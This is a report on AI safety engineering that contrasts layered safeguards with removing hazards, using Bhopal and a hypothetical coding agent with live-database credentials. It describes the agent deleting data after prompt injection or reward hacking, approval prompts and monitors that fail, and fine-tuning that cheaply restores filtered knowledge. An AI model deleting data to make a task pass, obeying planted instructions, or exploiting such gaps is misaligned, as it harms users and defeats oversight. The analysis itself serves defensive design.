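# Layered Safeguards and Hazard Removal in AI Deployment

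## Hazards, safeguards and the order in which they come

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems from injuring people or destroying things of value. They can either remove a danger or guard against it. A factory that stores a toxic chemical, for example, can stop using it, or keep it and add walls, alarms and a trained crew. Most plants do some of both. Companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. Critics argue that these companies rely too readily on filters, monitors and approval steps, which let them deploy systems whose underlying danger they should have removed. Defenders of layered protection reply that nobody yet knows how to remove the danger from a general-purpose AI model, and that several imperfect protections are better than one. The debate depends on some terms that safety engineers use more strictly than most people do.

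### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from that hazard, given who or what is exposed to it and which safeguards are in place. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), illustrates the difference with water on the floor of a room. The water is a slipping hazard, and mopping it up removes the hazard. A barrier across the doorway reduces the risk to almost nothing, but the water is still there, and the next person to move the barrier can slip on it.

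Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write the relation as a rough equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign stands only for interaction, so the formula is not meant for calculation. The example is again a chemical plant, whose owner can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from town (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Even as a loose formula, it implies that without a hazard there is no risk, whether or not the workers are protected. For an AI system, exposure means how much and how widely people use it, and what powers they give it. The same model has far less exposure when ten engineers try it in a laboratory than when ten million customers connect it to their email accounts.

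It is less clear what counts as a hazard in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, considers a system whose stated objective only partly matches what its developer wanted. The paper leaves open whether the mismatch is a hazard by itself or only in a superintelligent system that is also scheming. A more workable definition comes from the system-safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work Dobbe (2022) applies to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*: a hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surroundings, will lead to an accident. This definition directs attention to states a designer can do something about, such as the model being able to delete customer records, rather than to how capable the model is in general.

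A safeguard, or layer, is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm while the hazard remains. Workplace-safety bodies rank safeguards below removal in a list known as the hierarchy of controls. The HSA's version puts elimination first, with the removal of lead from petrol as its example. The second option is to swap the hazard for something less harmful, such as using toluene in place of the carcinogen benzene. The remaining options, in order, are isolation, engineering controls such as machine guards, administrative controls such as training and permits, and protective equipment. The HSA concedes that elimination is not always achievable. Swaps can also bring hazards of their own (toluene can cause severe neurological harm). Engineers call design that works at the top of this list inherently safer design. The HSA calls the swap "substitution", but in the argument about AI the word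 will mean nearly the reverse, adding safeguards instead of removing a hazard when removal was feasible.

### Layers with holes in them

Defense in depth is the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. *Defense in Depth*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase to the First World War, when armies dug successive lines of trenches in case the front one fell. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke similarly of "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and a last-resort shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators. After the war, government safety committees sorted these lines into three groups, one of which was features that made a reactor inherently safe. Early nuclear engineers therefore treated removing hazards as compatible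 with layering safeguards. The NRC's current definition, *Defense in depth*, emphasizes independent and redundant layers and rules out relying on any one of them alone.

AI developers have adopted this idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives the example of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters on its inputs and outputs, and a monitor as a further layer. For AI systems that take actions, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends, among other layers, a log of every action, human review of irreversible actions, and sandboxing. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what such a system can reach, for instance by cutting off internet access. It counts as a safeguard as long as an escape could damage something outside it.

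The usual picture of layered safeguards is a row of Swiss cheese slices, which the psychologist James Reason described for doctors in the *British Medical Journal* (Reason, 2000, *Human error*). Each slice is a defensive layer, and each hole is a weakness that keeps opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard reach a victim. Reason gives two sources for the holes. "Active failures" are slips and violations by the people at the controls, and are mostly short-lived. "Latent conditions", such as thin staffing or an alarm nobody trusts, result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years.

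In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) regard the Swiss cheese model as outdated because it assumes that failures are random. That criticism fits some retellings better than Reason's original. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that open and close at random, but Reason's latent conditions are hardly random. Managers create them, investigators can find them in advance, and one decision to cut staff could plausibly weaken every layer that relies on people.

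Another limit of Reason's Swiss cheese diagram matters more for AI. The diagram shows hazards at one end, losses at the other, and safeguards in between, with no place for removing the hazard itself. That is a reasonable simplification for a hospital, since surgeons cannot give up scalpels, but a software company may have more choice about which hazards to keep.

### A coding agent and a live database

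Suppose a small company runs an online booking service and keeps every booking in one live database. The company uses a coding agent to write code and to change the database's structure when new code requires it. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database connection, often with little human oversight. An engineer has given this agent a credential (a secret string that works like a password) with full administrator rights so that it can change the database. Any person or program with the credential can delete the database with one command.

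The agent could issue that command for several ordinary reasons. It might mistake the live database for a test copy. It might follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it might have picked up a bad habit from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. If training rewarded the underlying model whenever a test passed, the model may have learned shortcuts. When a database update keeps failing, one shortcut is to delete the database and create an empty one, on which the update runs without errors.

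The company's easiest response is to instruct the agent never to delete live data. This probably makes a deletion less likely, but the agent can still delete the data, and it will not apply the rule if it mistakes the live database for the test copy. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this kind of protection the "Pretty Please" prompt. The paper treats prompts, even combined with safety training, as a single layer of protection that some practitioners mistake for a complete defense.

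An approval prompt goes further by making the agent wait for an engineer to click "yes" before it runs a database command. This works as long as the engineer reads and understands the request, which is less likely for the fortieth request of the day than for the first. The company could also add a monitor, a separate program that checks each command and blocks the ones that look destructive. It will catch a plain deletion but may miss one in the middle of a long script.

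A backup limits the severity of the deletion rather than preventing it. The company restores last night's copy and loses a day of bookings. If the copy is in the same cloud account, however, the agent's credential may also give access to it, and the agent could then destroy both the original and the backup. The approval prompt and the monitor could also share a weakness if both rely on the agent's own summary of what a script does. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one condition defeats several safeguards at once.

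With all four measures running, the company has very likely cut its risk by a good margin, but the hazard is still as large as it was on the first day.

The company can instead withhold the credential from the agent. The agent works on a copy filled with invented bookings and writes its changes as a script, which an engineer runs on the live database. An agent that is confused, hijacked or trying to raise a test score then cannot delete the bookings itself, whether or not the monitor is on. This arrangement takes engineers' time and slows updates, and the copy will not reveal bugs that appear only with real data. The company can also easily leave the hazard in place by mistake, for example by keeping the credential in a configuration file that the agent can open. Part of the hazard also moves to the engineer, who may run a bad script without reading it. A sensible company would keep backups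 in any case, because disks fail.

### What "root cause" will mean

Suppose the company kept the credential and the database was lost. Investigators could identify the root cause as the agent's mistake, the engineer's click, the monitor's failure to catch the mistake, the badly placed backup, the credential, or the manager who wanted faster releases.

Hospitals use "root cause analysis" heavily and have a standard definition of a root cause. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of surgical incidents in Scotland, defines it as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. Several items on the company's list could fit this definition, which is roughly why critics dislike the phrase. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, calls it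 misleading because it implies a single cause and a straight line from cause to effect. According to Dobbe, Leveson objects that analyzing chains of events leads investigators to technical faults and operator errors and away from the organization around them.

Kroll and colleagues stress that many accidents arise from interactions among parts, have no single root cause, and can happen when no component has failed. They give Chernobyl as an example, writing that the investigation found neither a specific component failure nor a departure from procedure by the operators. Reason, by contrast, writes that the operators wrongly violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another. All of them agree that an inquiry should look beyond the operators' actions.

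Doubts about single causes are not a reason to keep hazards. Kroll and colleagues themselves say it is better to design a system without points of hazard, and they criticize AI research for neglecting this approach. Dobbe draws the same lesson from Leveson.

From here on, "root cause" means a hazard whose removal would have prevented the harm whatever the safeguards did. The credential fits this definition, but the engineer's click and the misplaced backup do not, because both were safeguard failures. The manager's hurry made the deletion more likely but did not make it possible, so it is a contributing factor, and perhaps the most useful one for explaining why anyone issued the credential. An accident can have more than one root cause. A database that lets a single command erase everything would also qualify.

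The test is too easy to pass if any removal counts, since a company could eliminate the risk of losing a database by giup computers altogether. The removal has to be feasible, which means it leaves most of the system's purpose intact without imposing too great a burden. People will disagree about which removals are feasible, and they disagree sharply in the case of general-purpose AI models.

### Three separate claims

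The complaint that safeguards let companies deploy systems they should have fixed contains three claims. Each can be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

**Substitution** is the claim that developers add safeguards instead of removing a hazard they could feasibly remove. At the booking company, it would mean that the engineers could have withheld the credential without much difficulty but added a monitor instead. Kroll and colleagues describe something close to this when they say that AI developers habitually delegate safety to filters, prompts and models that guard other models. A critic who alleges substitution has to show that the hazard could have been removed and that the safeguards displaced its removal. Showing that the company left the hazard in place is not enough, since it may never have thought of removing it.

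**Licensing** is the claim that layered safeguards lead to deployments that would not otherwise have happened. In this case, the manager would have refused to give the agent access to the live database, but agreed once somebody mentioned backups. Some companies' written rules make safeguards a condition of release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes Amazon's safety framework as barring public deployment of a model past certain capability thresholds unless it has appropriate mitigations. Such a rule cannot show that licensing occurred, because that depends on what Amazon would have done if no safeguards had been available. Licensing is also not a fault in itself, since the deployment may be a good one if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

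The claim that layers protect less than they seem to is about performance, so tests can provide direct evidence about it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, favor defense in depth over reliance on any single technique, and ask whether current techniques would fail together. The HSA gives the example of the single-use dust mask, which does little against fine particles and may increase the risk by making its wearer feel safe.

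If the booking company's agent exists to make urgent repairs to live data, there may be no feasible way to remove the hazard, and the backups can license the agent's use without substituting for removal. If the company would have handed over the credential even without a monitor, the monitor didn't license that decision, though it may still have distracted the engineers from a better design. If the layers work as well as their owners believe, both substitution and licensing can occur with little harm. The serious charge against layered safeguards therefore requires that the protection be weaker than its owners believe and that a decision rested on it, through substitution, licensing or both.

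## The case for removing the hazard first

Chemical engineers have complained since the 1970s that added safeguards take the place of better design. Their case rests largely on two accidents, at Flixborough in England and at Bhopal in India.

On June 1, 1974, a cloud of flammable vapor exploded at the Flixborough chemical plant and killed 28 of the 72 people on the site. A hasty modification to the equipment probably caused the leak, so one lesson was to control modifications better. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much to leak. The plant oxidized cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, but each pass through the reactors converted only a small part of it. The rest had to go round repeatedly, and Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* calls these extra trips "free rides". This inefficiency made the process more dangerous because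 the plant had to hold a large stock of hot liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point, and any leak turned straight into vapor and spray.

Kletz presented his alternative in a lecture in December 1977 and published it the following May as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, who worked for decades in process design and safety, retells the argument in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Kletz asked whether plants really needed large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether something less hazardous would do, and whether the process had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. Designers had seldom asked these questions and instead accepted whatever inventory (the amount of material held in the plant) the design called for, then added equipment to control it.

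### Four strategies and a ranking

Engineers now group the ways of making a plant inherently safer into four strategies: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimizing means keeping less of the hazardous material. A training course from Sandia National Laboratories (2012) describes how Dow Chemical did this after buying a plant in Portugal that made phosgene, a highly poisonous gas. One pipeline held 7.5 tonnes of liquid chlorine, and Dow cut that by 90 percent by piping the chlorine as a gas. The largest single inventory in the plant fell from 50 tonnes to one, and the project earned a 46 percent return on investment.

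Chemical engineers use "substitute" to mean replacing a material with a less hazardous one. In one of Kletz's examples, a treatment works can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulfuric acid, which corrodes equipment and injures people when it spills. Carbon dioxide also makes an overdose impossible, since any excess does not dissolve.

Moderating means keeping the material but handling it in a less hazardous form. In 1867 Alfred Nobel absorbed nitroglycerine in an inert carrier to make dynamite, which is much safer to handle. CEP (2023) describes this as an early case of inherently safer design. The same article gives an example of simplifying. Workers at a plant had tested key relief valves, which let gas out before a vessel bursts, and put them back the wrong way round. The inlet and outlet flanges were identical, so the plant changed them to make the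 valves fit only one way. According to Sandia's course, simplifying is a weaker kind of inherent safety because the underlying hazard is still there.

Engineers also rank all safety measures by how much has to go right for them to work. The order is inherent, passive, active, procedural. For fire, the inherent measure is to use a material that does not burn. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A water spray is active because someone or something has to start it, and the valves may not open. A permit system for welding is procedural and protects the plant only as long as people follow it. The ranking resembles the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety, but it separates passive equipment from active equipment.

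The boundaries between inherent safety and other kinds of safeguard are loose, but they sometimes matter. Hendershot asks whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction counts as inherent or passive safety, and answers that it doesn't matter if the design is good. It does matter for refrigeration, which the standard lists give as a way to moderate a hazard, even though a refrigeration unit is a machine that someone can turn off.

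Inherent measures rank highest because nobody can defeat them without changing the process itself. A manager can cancel an alarm's maintenance to save money, and the plant will run as before, perhaps for years. If the process doesn't use a hazardous chemical, a cut like that can't introduce the hazard.

### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800 and notes estimates of up to 10,000 for the first few days. The Indian government later confirmed 15,248 deaths and more than half a million injuries, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024).

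The gas was mostly methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile liquid that is highly toxic and reacts violently with water. MIC was an intermediate, which the plant turned into the insecticide carbaryl rather than selling. The subsidiary at first imported its intermediates in fairly small quantities, but competition pushed it to make them on site, and it completed the last section of the plant in 1980. Part of the process ran in batches, so the design called for some storage between stages, which the operators were supposed to keep to a minimum, according to the petroleum-engineering magazine JPT. The plant had three tanks of 57 cubic meters each, one of them for emergencies and off-specification product.

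Tank 610 held 41 tonnes of MIC that night, according to Union Carbide's own investigation, which Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarizes. The Indian government's investigators put the figure at 42. The next stage of the process used no more than three tonnes a day, so the tank held at least about two weeks' supply. The reasons for this stock were ordinary. The plant was losing money, and the company had decided to close it by the end of December. Operators made a last batch of MIC in October, meaning to use it up, but the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi led to unrest and a curfew, which interrupted work until the end of November. When the operators tried to empty the tank by pressurizing it, it would not hold pressure.

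Union Carbide estimated that between 450 and 900 kilograms of water entered the tank that night. The reaction heated the contents to more than 200°C, the relief valve opened, and gas escaped for about two hours. Broughton puts the release at more than 40 tons. Loss Prevention Bulletin's later figure of 28 to 30 tons is probably more accurate because it accounts for the 12.5 tonnes of residue that investigators found in the tank.

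Company and government investigators disagreed about how the water got in and who was to blame, but they agreed on the condition of the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, which slows any reaction | Off since June, without coolant; MIC at about 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn operators of a reaction | Out of use; nobody had reset it for the warmer tank |
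| Slip blinds (plates that close off a pipe) | Keep washing water out of the tanks | Not in place |
| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October 23; a supervisor started its pumps during the release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service, with a corroded section of pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Contain gas with a water spray | Could not reach the gas, which came out about 30 meters up |

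This list supports two accounts of the disaster. The 1985 article in Loss Prevention Bulletin attributes the disaster to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". The government's scientists began their list of causes with the "needless storage" of large quantities of MIC. Defenders of layered protection can fairly use the first account to argue that Bhopal is little evidence about how working layers perform, because most of the layers there were not working.

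The chemical engineer Fiona Macleod wrote in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal* (2014) that working safeguards could have prevented the Bhopal catastrophe or made it much less severe. Ten years later, in the same journal's anniversary issue, she was less sure. She thought the gas would probably have overloaded even a fully working scrubber, and that nobody could know whether the flare would have handled it. Cooling might have made the most difference, since a slower reaction would have given the operators more time.

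The effect of a smaller inventory is easier to work out, at least as an upper limit. The design allowed the tank to be no more than half full, or 25 to 30 tonnes. Obeying that limit would have made the release smaller but still left a dangerous amount of MIC beside a crowded city. The limit was also only a rule about how to use a large tank, and the operators broke it as they broke the others. (Sandia's course likewise notes that storing less material "requires administrative control".) A tank built to hold one day's supply could have released about three tonnes, less than a tenth of what Tank 610 contained, even with every safeguard switched off. With no tank, only the MIC in the pipes and process equipment could have escaped. Nobody can confidently convert those tonnages into lives, because deaths depended on the wind, the hour and how people fled.

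The chemical engineer David Edwards, also in the 2014 issue, argues that the plant should not have stored MIC at all. He adds that the same raw materials make carbaryl without producing any MIC if they react in a different order. Union Carbide had earlier used that route, and moved to MIC because the newer process was more efficient. The older route would not have made the plant harmless, since both routes start from phosgene, but it would have removed the MIC in Tank 610. A plant could also make MIC and use it without storing it, as DuPont began doing in Texas in 1985, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Some companies had apparently reached a similar view before the accident. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese firms would not keep MIC in large tanks.

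Removal was therefore feasible, and the stored MIC was a root cause in the sense defined earlier. It is harder to show that the company kept it because of the safeguards. Ellis says in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that similar plants around the world justified large toxic inventories by arguing that safeguards made a release unlikely enough. But Ellis is a safety consultant writing thirty years later, and he cites no company documents to support the claim.

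### Why engineers distrust layers

One objection to safeguards is that someone has to maintain them for as long as the plant runs. In *Rethink your approach to process safety* (Chemical Processing, 2007), Hendershot notes that equipment wears out, people make mistakes, and the management systems meant to catch both deteriorate. He thinks that maintaining those systems over the long term may be the hardest problem in chemical process safety. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank overflowed and exploded after its level gauge failed. The tank had an independent high-level switch for this situation, but Ellis notes that maintenance work had left the switch in a failed position.

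Upkeep also costs money. Edwards cites industry estimates that safety, health and environmental equipment makes up 10 to 50 percent of the capital cost of a conventional plant. The range is wide, but even 10 percent is an expense that a struggling business might cut.

That is what happened at Bhopal, and it is why the six failures in the table above should be read as connected. In 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and a savings program the year before had made deep cuts in staff, maintenance and training. The company shut down the refrigeration to save money and sent the coolant elsewhere. The procedure for fitting slip blinds required help from a maintenance crew, but the night shift no longer had one. Managers also seem to have thought that the danger had largely passed once the plant stopped making MIC, although the tank was still full of it. The National Research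 Council treats these management failures as a root cause, using the phrase more broadly than this report does. Engineers who calculate that six safeguards are unlikely to fail together usually have in mind separate faults, such as a stuck valve or a tired operator, but a manager who cuts spending can weaken all six at once.

The third objection is that nobody can list all the ways a hazard might cause harm. To design a safeguard against an accident, someone has to foresee how the accident could happen. Forty years later, investigators still disagree about how the water reached Tank 610 at Bhopal. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur with a hose, while the government's scientists thought water from pipe cleaning had run back through a shared vent line.

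Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, reconstruct a longer chain of events, in which each step looked sensible:

1. To save money, the builders made the tank's vent pipes of carbon steel, which rusts, instead of the stainless steel in Union Carbide's design standard. A constant flow of nitrogen, there to prevent fires, would also keep moist air out and the pipes free of rust.
2. The pumps that moved MIC out of the tank proved unreliable, so operators began pushing it out with nitrogen pressure instead. For this they had to keep the vent valve closed, which stopped the protective flow.
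3. The pipes rusted. Rust makes MIC form a solid that clogs pipes and keeps valves from closing properly.
4. Workers took to flushing out the solid with water, the one common substance that should never have come near the tank.

On this account, somebody tried to clean the valve above Tank 610 on the night of the disaster, and the water drained through a second, leaking valve into the MIC. The evidence is circumstantial, but the theory explains why the tank would not hold pressure, and it does not require a saboteur. Only an exceptional safety review could have predicted this sequence at the design stage, but leaving out the tank would have made that prediction unnecessary.

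Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, is the strongest counterexample to this argument. It also stored MIC, but always at or below 5°C, and Broughton describes its safety standards as far higher than Bhopal's. It had no comparable disaster. Two plants are weak evidence, but they suggest that layered safeguards can work when people maintain them.

Even so, the hazard at Institute remained. In August 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned the plant, a pressurized vessel exploded there and killed two employees. The National Research Council reports that debris hit a 6,700-gallon MIC tank about 70 feet away, which was protected by a steel blast mat. The tank's presence is also hard to reconcile with Ellis's statement that Union Carbide decided after Bhopal to reduce and eliminate such storage at all its similar plants.

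### What the engineers concede

In the 1978 paper, Kletz asked only that designers make a low inventory of dangerous chemicals one of their aims, and he later called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". He never proposed abolishing these chemicals, and he wrote that he did not want a ban on plants with large inventories. Alternatives, he wrote, would take time and might often be impossible, and good design and operation could keep large stocks under control where they were essential.

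Often the property that makes a thing dangerous also makes it useful. Gasoline has to burn, and an airliner has to fly fast and high. Flying is therefore a poor choice by the standard of inherent safety. Sandia's course lists the hazards of altitude, speed, fuel and thin outside air, and includes the question of whether crossing the country by road would be safer. Hendershot cites air travel as proof that well-managed safeguards can make a very hazardous activity extremely safe. He also credits layers of protection with significantly improving the chemical industry's safety record.

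Removing one hazard can also create another. The best-documented case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers developed in the 1930s as a safer refrigerant than ammonia or light hydrocarbons. CFCs do not burn and are not very poisonous, so they were a clear improvement by the standards of the time. Decades later, scientists found that they damage the ozone layer, and industry had to phase many of them out. Dow's phosgene project also used a CFC, Freon 114, in place of cooling water to keep water out of the process.

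Going back to hydrocarbon refrigerants brought back the old danger that the several kilograms in a home refrigerator could leak and fill a kitchen with an explosive mixture. Manufacturers redesigned the appliance to need as little as a couple of hundred grams. Keeping a flammable refrigerant but minimizing the amount worked better than simply swapping one refrigerant for another.

In other cases the hazard only moves. A water treatment works that replaces chlorine with bleach is safer for its neighbors, but the factory that makes the bleach may need more chlorine. A plant that installs a smaller storage tank may have to switch from rail deliveries to trucks, with ten times as many shipments. Hendershot describes a plant choosing between one 90-ton rail car of chlorine and ninety one-ton cylinders. People living a few miles away would prefer the cylinders, because a leak from one would probably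 not reach them. The workers would prefer the rail car, because they would have to connect and disconnect it only once. Both groups are right about their own risk, and the term "inherently safer" does not specify whose risk should count for more.

The pumps at Bhopal are another example. Their seals leaked, and in February 1982 one failed seal put sixteen employees in the hospital. Doing without the pumps removed a hazard and simplified the plant, but if Bloch and Vaughen are right, it also started the rust. Removing a hazard evidently needs as much scrutiny as adding a safeguard, particularly when other parts of the system depend on what is being removed.

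While a process exists only on paper, a chemist can choose another reaction for little more than the cost of the research. Once the company has bought the equipment and customers have built their own processes around the product, the same change may require a new plant. This is a reason to ask early whether a hazard can be removed, but the question is still worth asking later. Dow cut its inventories in a plant that was already running, and some American jurisdictions now require reviews of inherently safer options.

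Companies often pass up removal even when it would save them money. Kletz's example is Higee, a compact rotating machine for separating liquids and gases, which holds less material than a conventional distillation column and can halve the cost of the distillation equipment. Very few were in use, even at the company that invented it. Distillation equipment was a small part of a project's cost, and no project manager wanted to risk a late start for a small saving. Edwards adds that early cost estimates tend to assume the usual safety equipment, so a design that could do without it gets no credit. In both accounts, designers keep familiar designs and their safeguards mostly because nobody has the time or incentive to question them. Neither man accuses designers of consciously choosing safeguards over removal.

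Most plants still need layers of protection for the hazards that remain. Hendershot advises asking four questions in order. Can the hazard be eliminated? If not, can it be made smaller? Do the changes create new hazards or enlarge others? What passive, active and procedural protection do the remaining hazards require? He complains that engineers too often go straight to the last question.

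## What removing the hazard means for an AI agent

The booking company removes a hazard simply by withholding the database credential from its coding agent. Kletz's four strategies suggest other ways to remove hazards, and researchers have proposed or tested some version of each for AI. The strategies work best on what an agent can access, because its owner controls that. They are harder to apply to the underlying model's knowledge and tendencies, which come from training and which engineers cannot reliably remove afterward.

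### Fewer powers

Minimizing an agent's powers is standard practice in computer security. Since the 1970s, engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents through narrow permissions for each tool and credentials that work only for particular purposes.

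If the booking company's agent has to change the live database once a week, the company can issue it a credential that expires after ten minutes. The hazard is just as large during those ten minutes, because the agent has full power, but anyone who finds the credential in a log file the next day can't use it. Cutting the network route does more, because an agent with no way to send data out can't leak customer records, even if it has read them and been tricked into trying to send them.

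The agent still has the powers its job requires, and someone has to work those out in advance. Progent, a research system, has a language model write rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A conventional program then enforces the rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with a small open model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking tasks while reading text with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent. An attack written to fool the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time.

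With this protection, the agent under attack completed 27 percent of its tasks instead of 45 percent and needed about fifteen times as many model calls. The test covered one weak model and one hand-written attack, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also removes the hazard only partly, since the rule-writing model can widen the agent's permissions during a task.

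### Knowledge the model never had

A model that can explain how to make a virus more transmissible is dangerous even without tools. Developers usually train such a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove the refusal with further training, often within a few hundred steps.

The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They first searched every document for keywords, and more than 90 percent passed without further review. In one version, they then ran the rest through a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to determine which to discard. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

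The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

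Later work has improved the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation, compared with only about 30 times less when they filtered whole documents. Both effects grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because even the largest model in the study was small by commercial standards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and pushed a model away from medical text during training. Restoring its medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

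How durable this is depends on who has the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) correctly argues that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but a user with the weights can still teach it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that biologists use to study proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

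That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the main obstacle, and note that the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Protein sequences are much easier to get, so filtering probably protects a protein model less than it protects a chatbot.

For an agent, the bigger problem is that it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. The researchers note that a person who can find the passage may not need the model, although a novice might still want help understanding it. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it stopped models from using the passages. No combination of defenses withstood further training and lookup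 when the two were used together.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests another method, confining the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network during training so that developers can delete that part. A developer could then keep a full version for trusted users. According to the paper, though, a model with that part deleted would probably also still be able to use the information by looking it up. The largest model tested had only 254 million parameters.

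Filtering also removes facts much better than it removes habits. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. If so, filtering would do little to stop a coding agent from deleting a database to get an update to run. No obvious set of documents teaches that behavior, and the agent needs to know the delete command for legitimate work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises a similar doubt about filtering out hacking knowledge, since defenders need to know much of what attackers know.

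Even where filtering should work, developers may not have used it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model whose developers filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content, then trained it to behave safely. They left filtering for specific harms to future work. This is weak evidence that developers add safeguards instead of removing hazards, because the delay could have had other causes.

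### Doing without the agent

Kletz's second strategy would replace the agent with something less hazardous. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a replacement, called Scientist AI. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes it, one part of the system would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. Neither part would have goals or take actions. The hope is that a system without goals would have no reason to deceive people or seek power.

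People could still misuse the answers, and agency could return in at least two ways. Anyone could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could run that loop, and the loop would be an agent. Training might also produce something like unintended goals, for example if the system learned to make self-fulfilling predictions.

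Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. The system would need to be trained from scratch with new methods, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* says that only substantial experiments can establish whether it fits with how companies now build models. One proposed use is as a guardrail on ordinary agents, which would add a safeguard without removing the agent.

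In 2025, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made a narrower proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They rank AI systems by how much control people hand over, up to agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, so developers should not build agents at the highest level and should keep a person in control.

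This proposal would remove the most open-ended agents and leave the rest. Keeping a person in control takes that person's time, which is much of what customers hope to save by buying an agent. It is also hard to say when an agent becomes fully autonomous. Coding agents already write and run code all day, so whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on how tightly its owner confines it. If "a person in control" comes to mean someone clicking "yes" forty times a day, the proposal relies on the weakest safeguard in the booking company's list.

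### Actions that someone can undo

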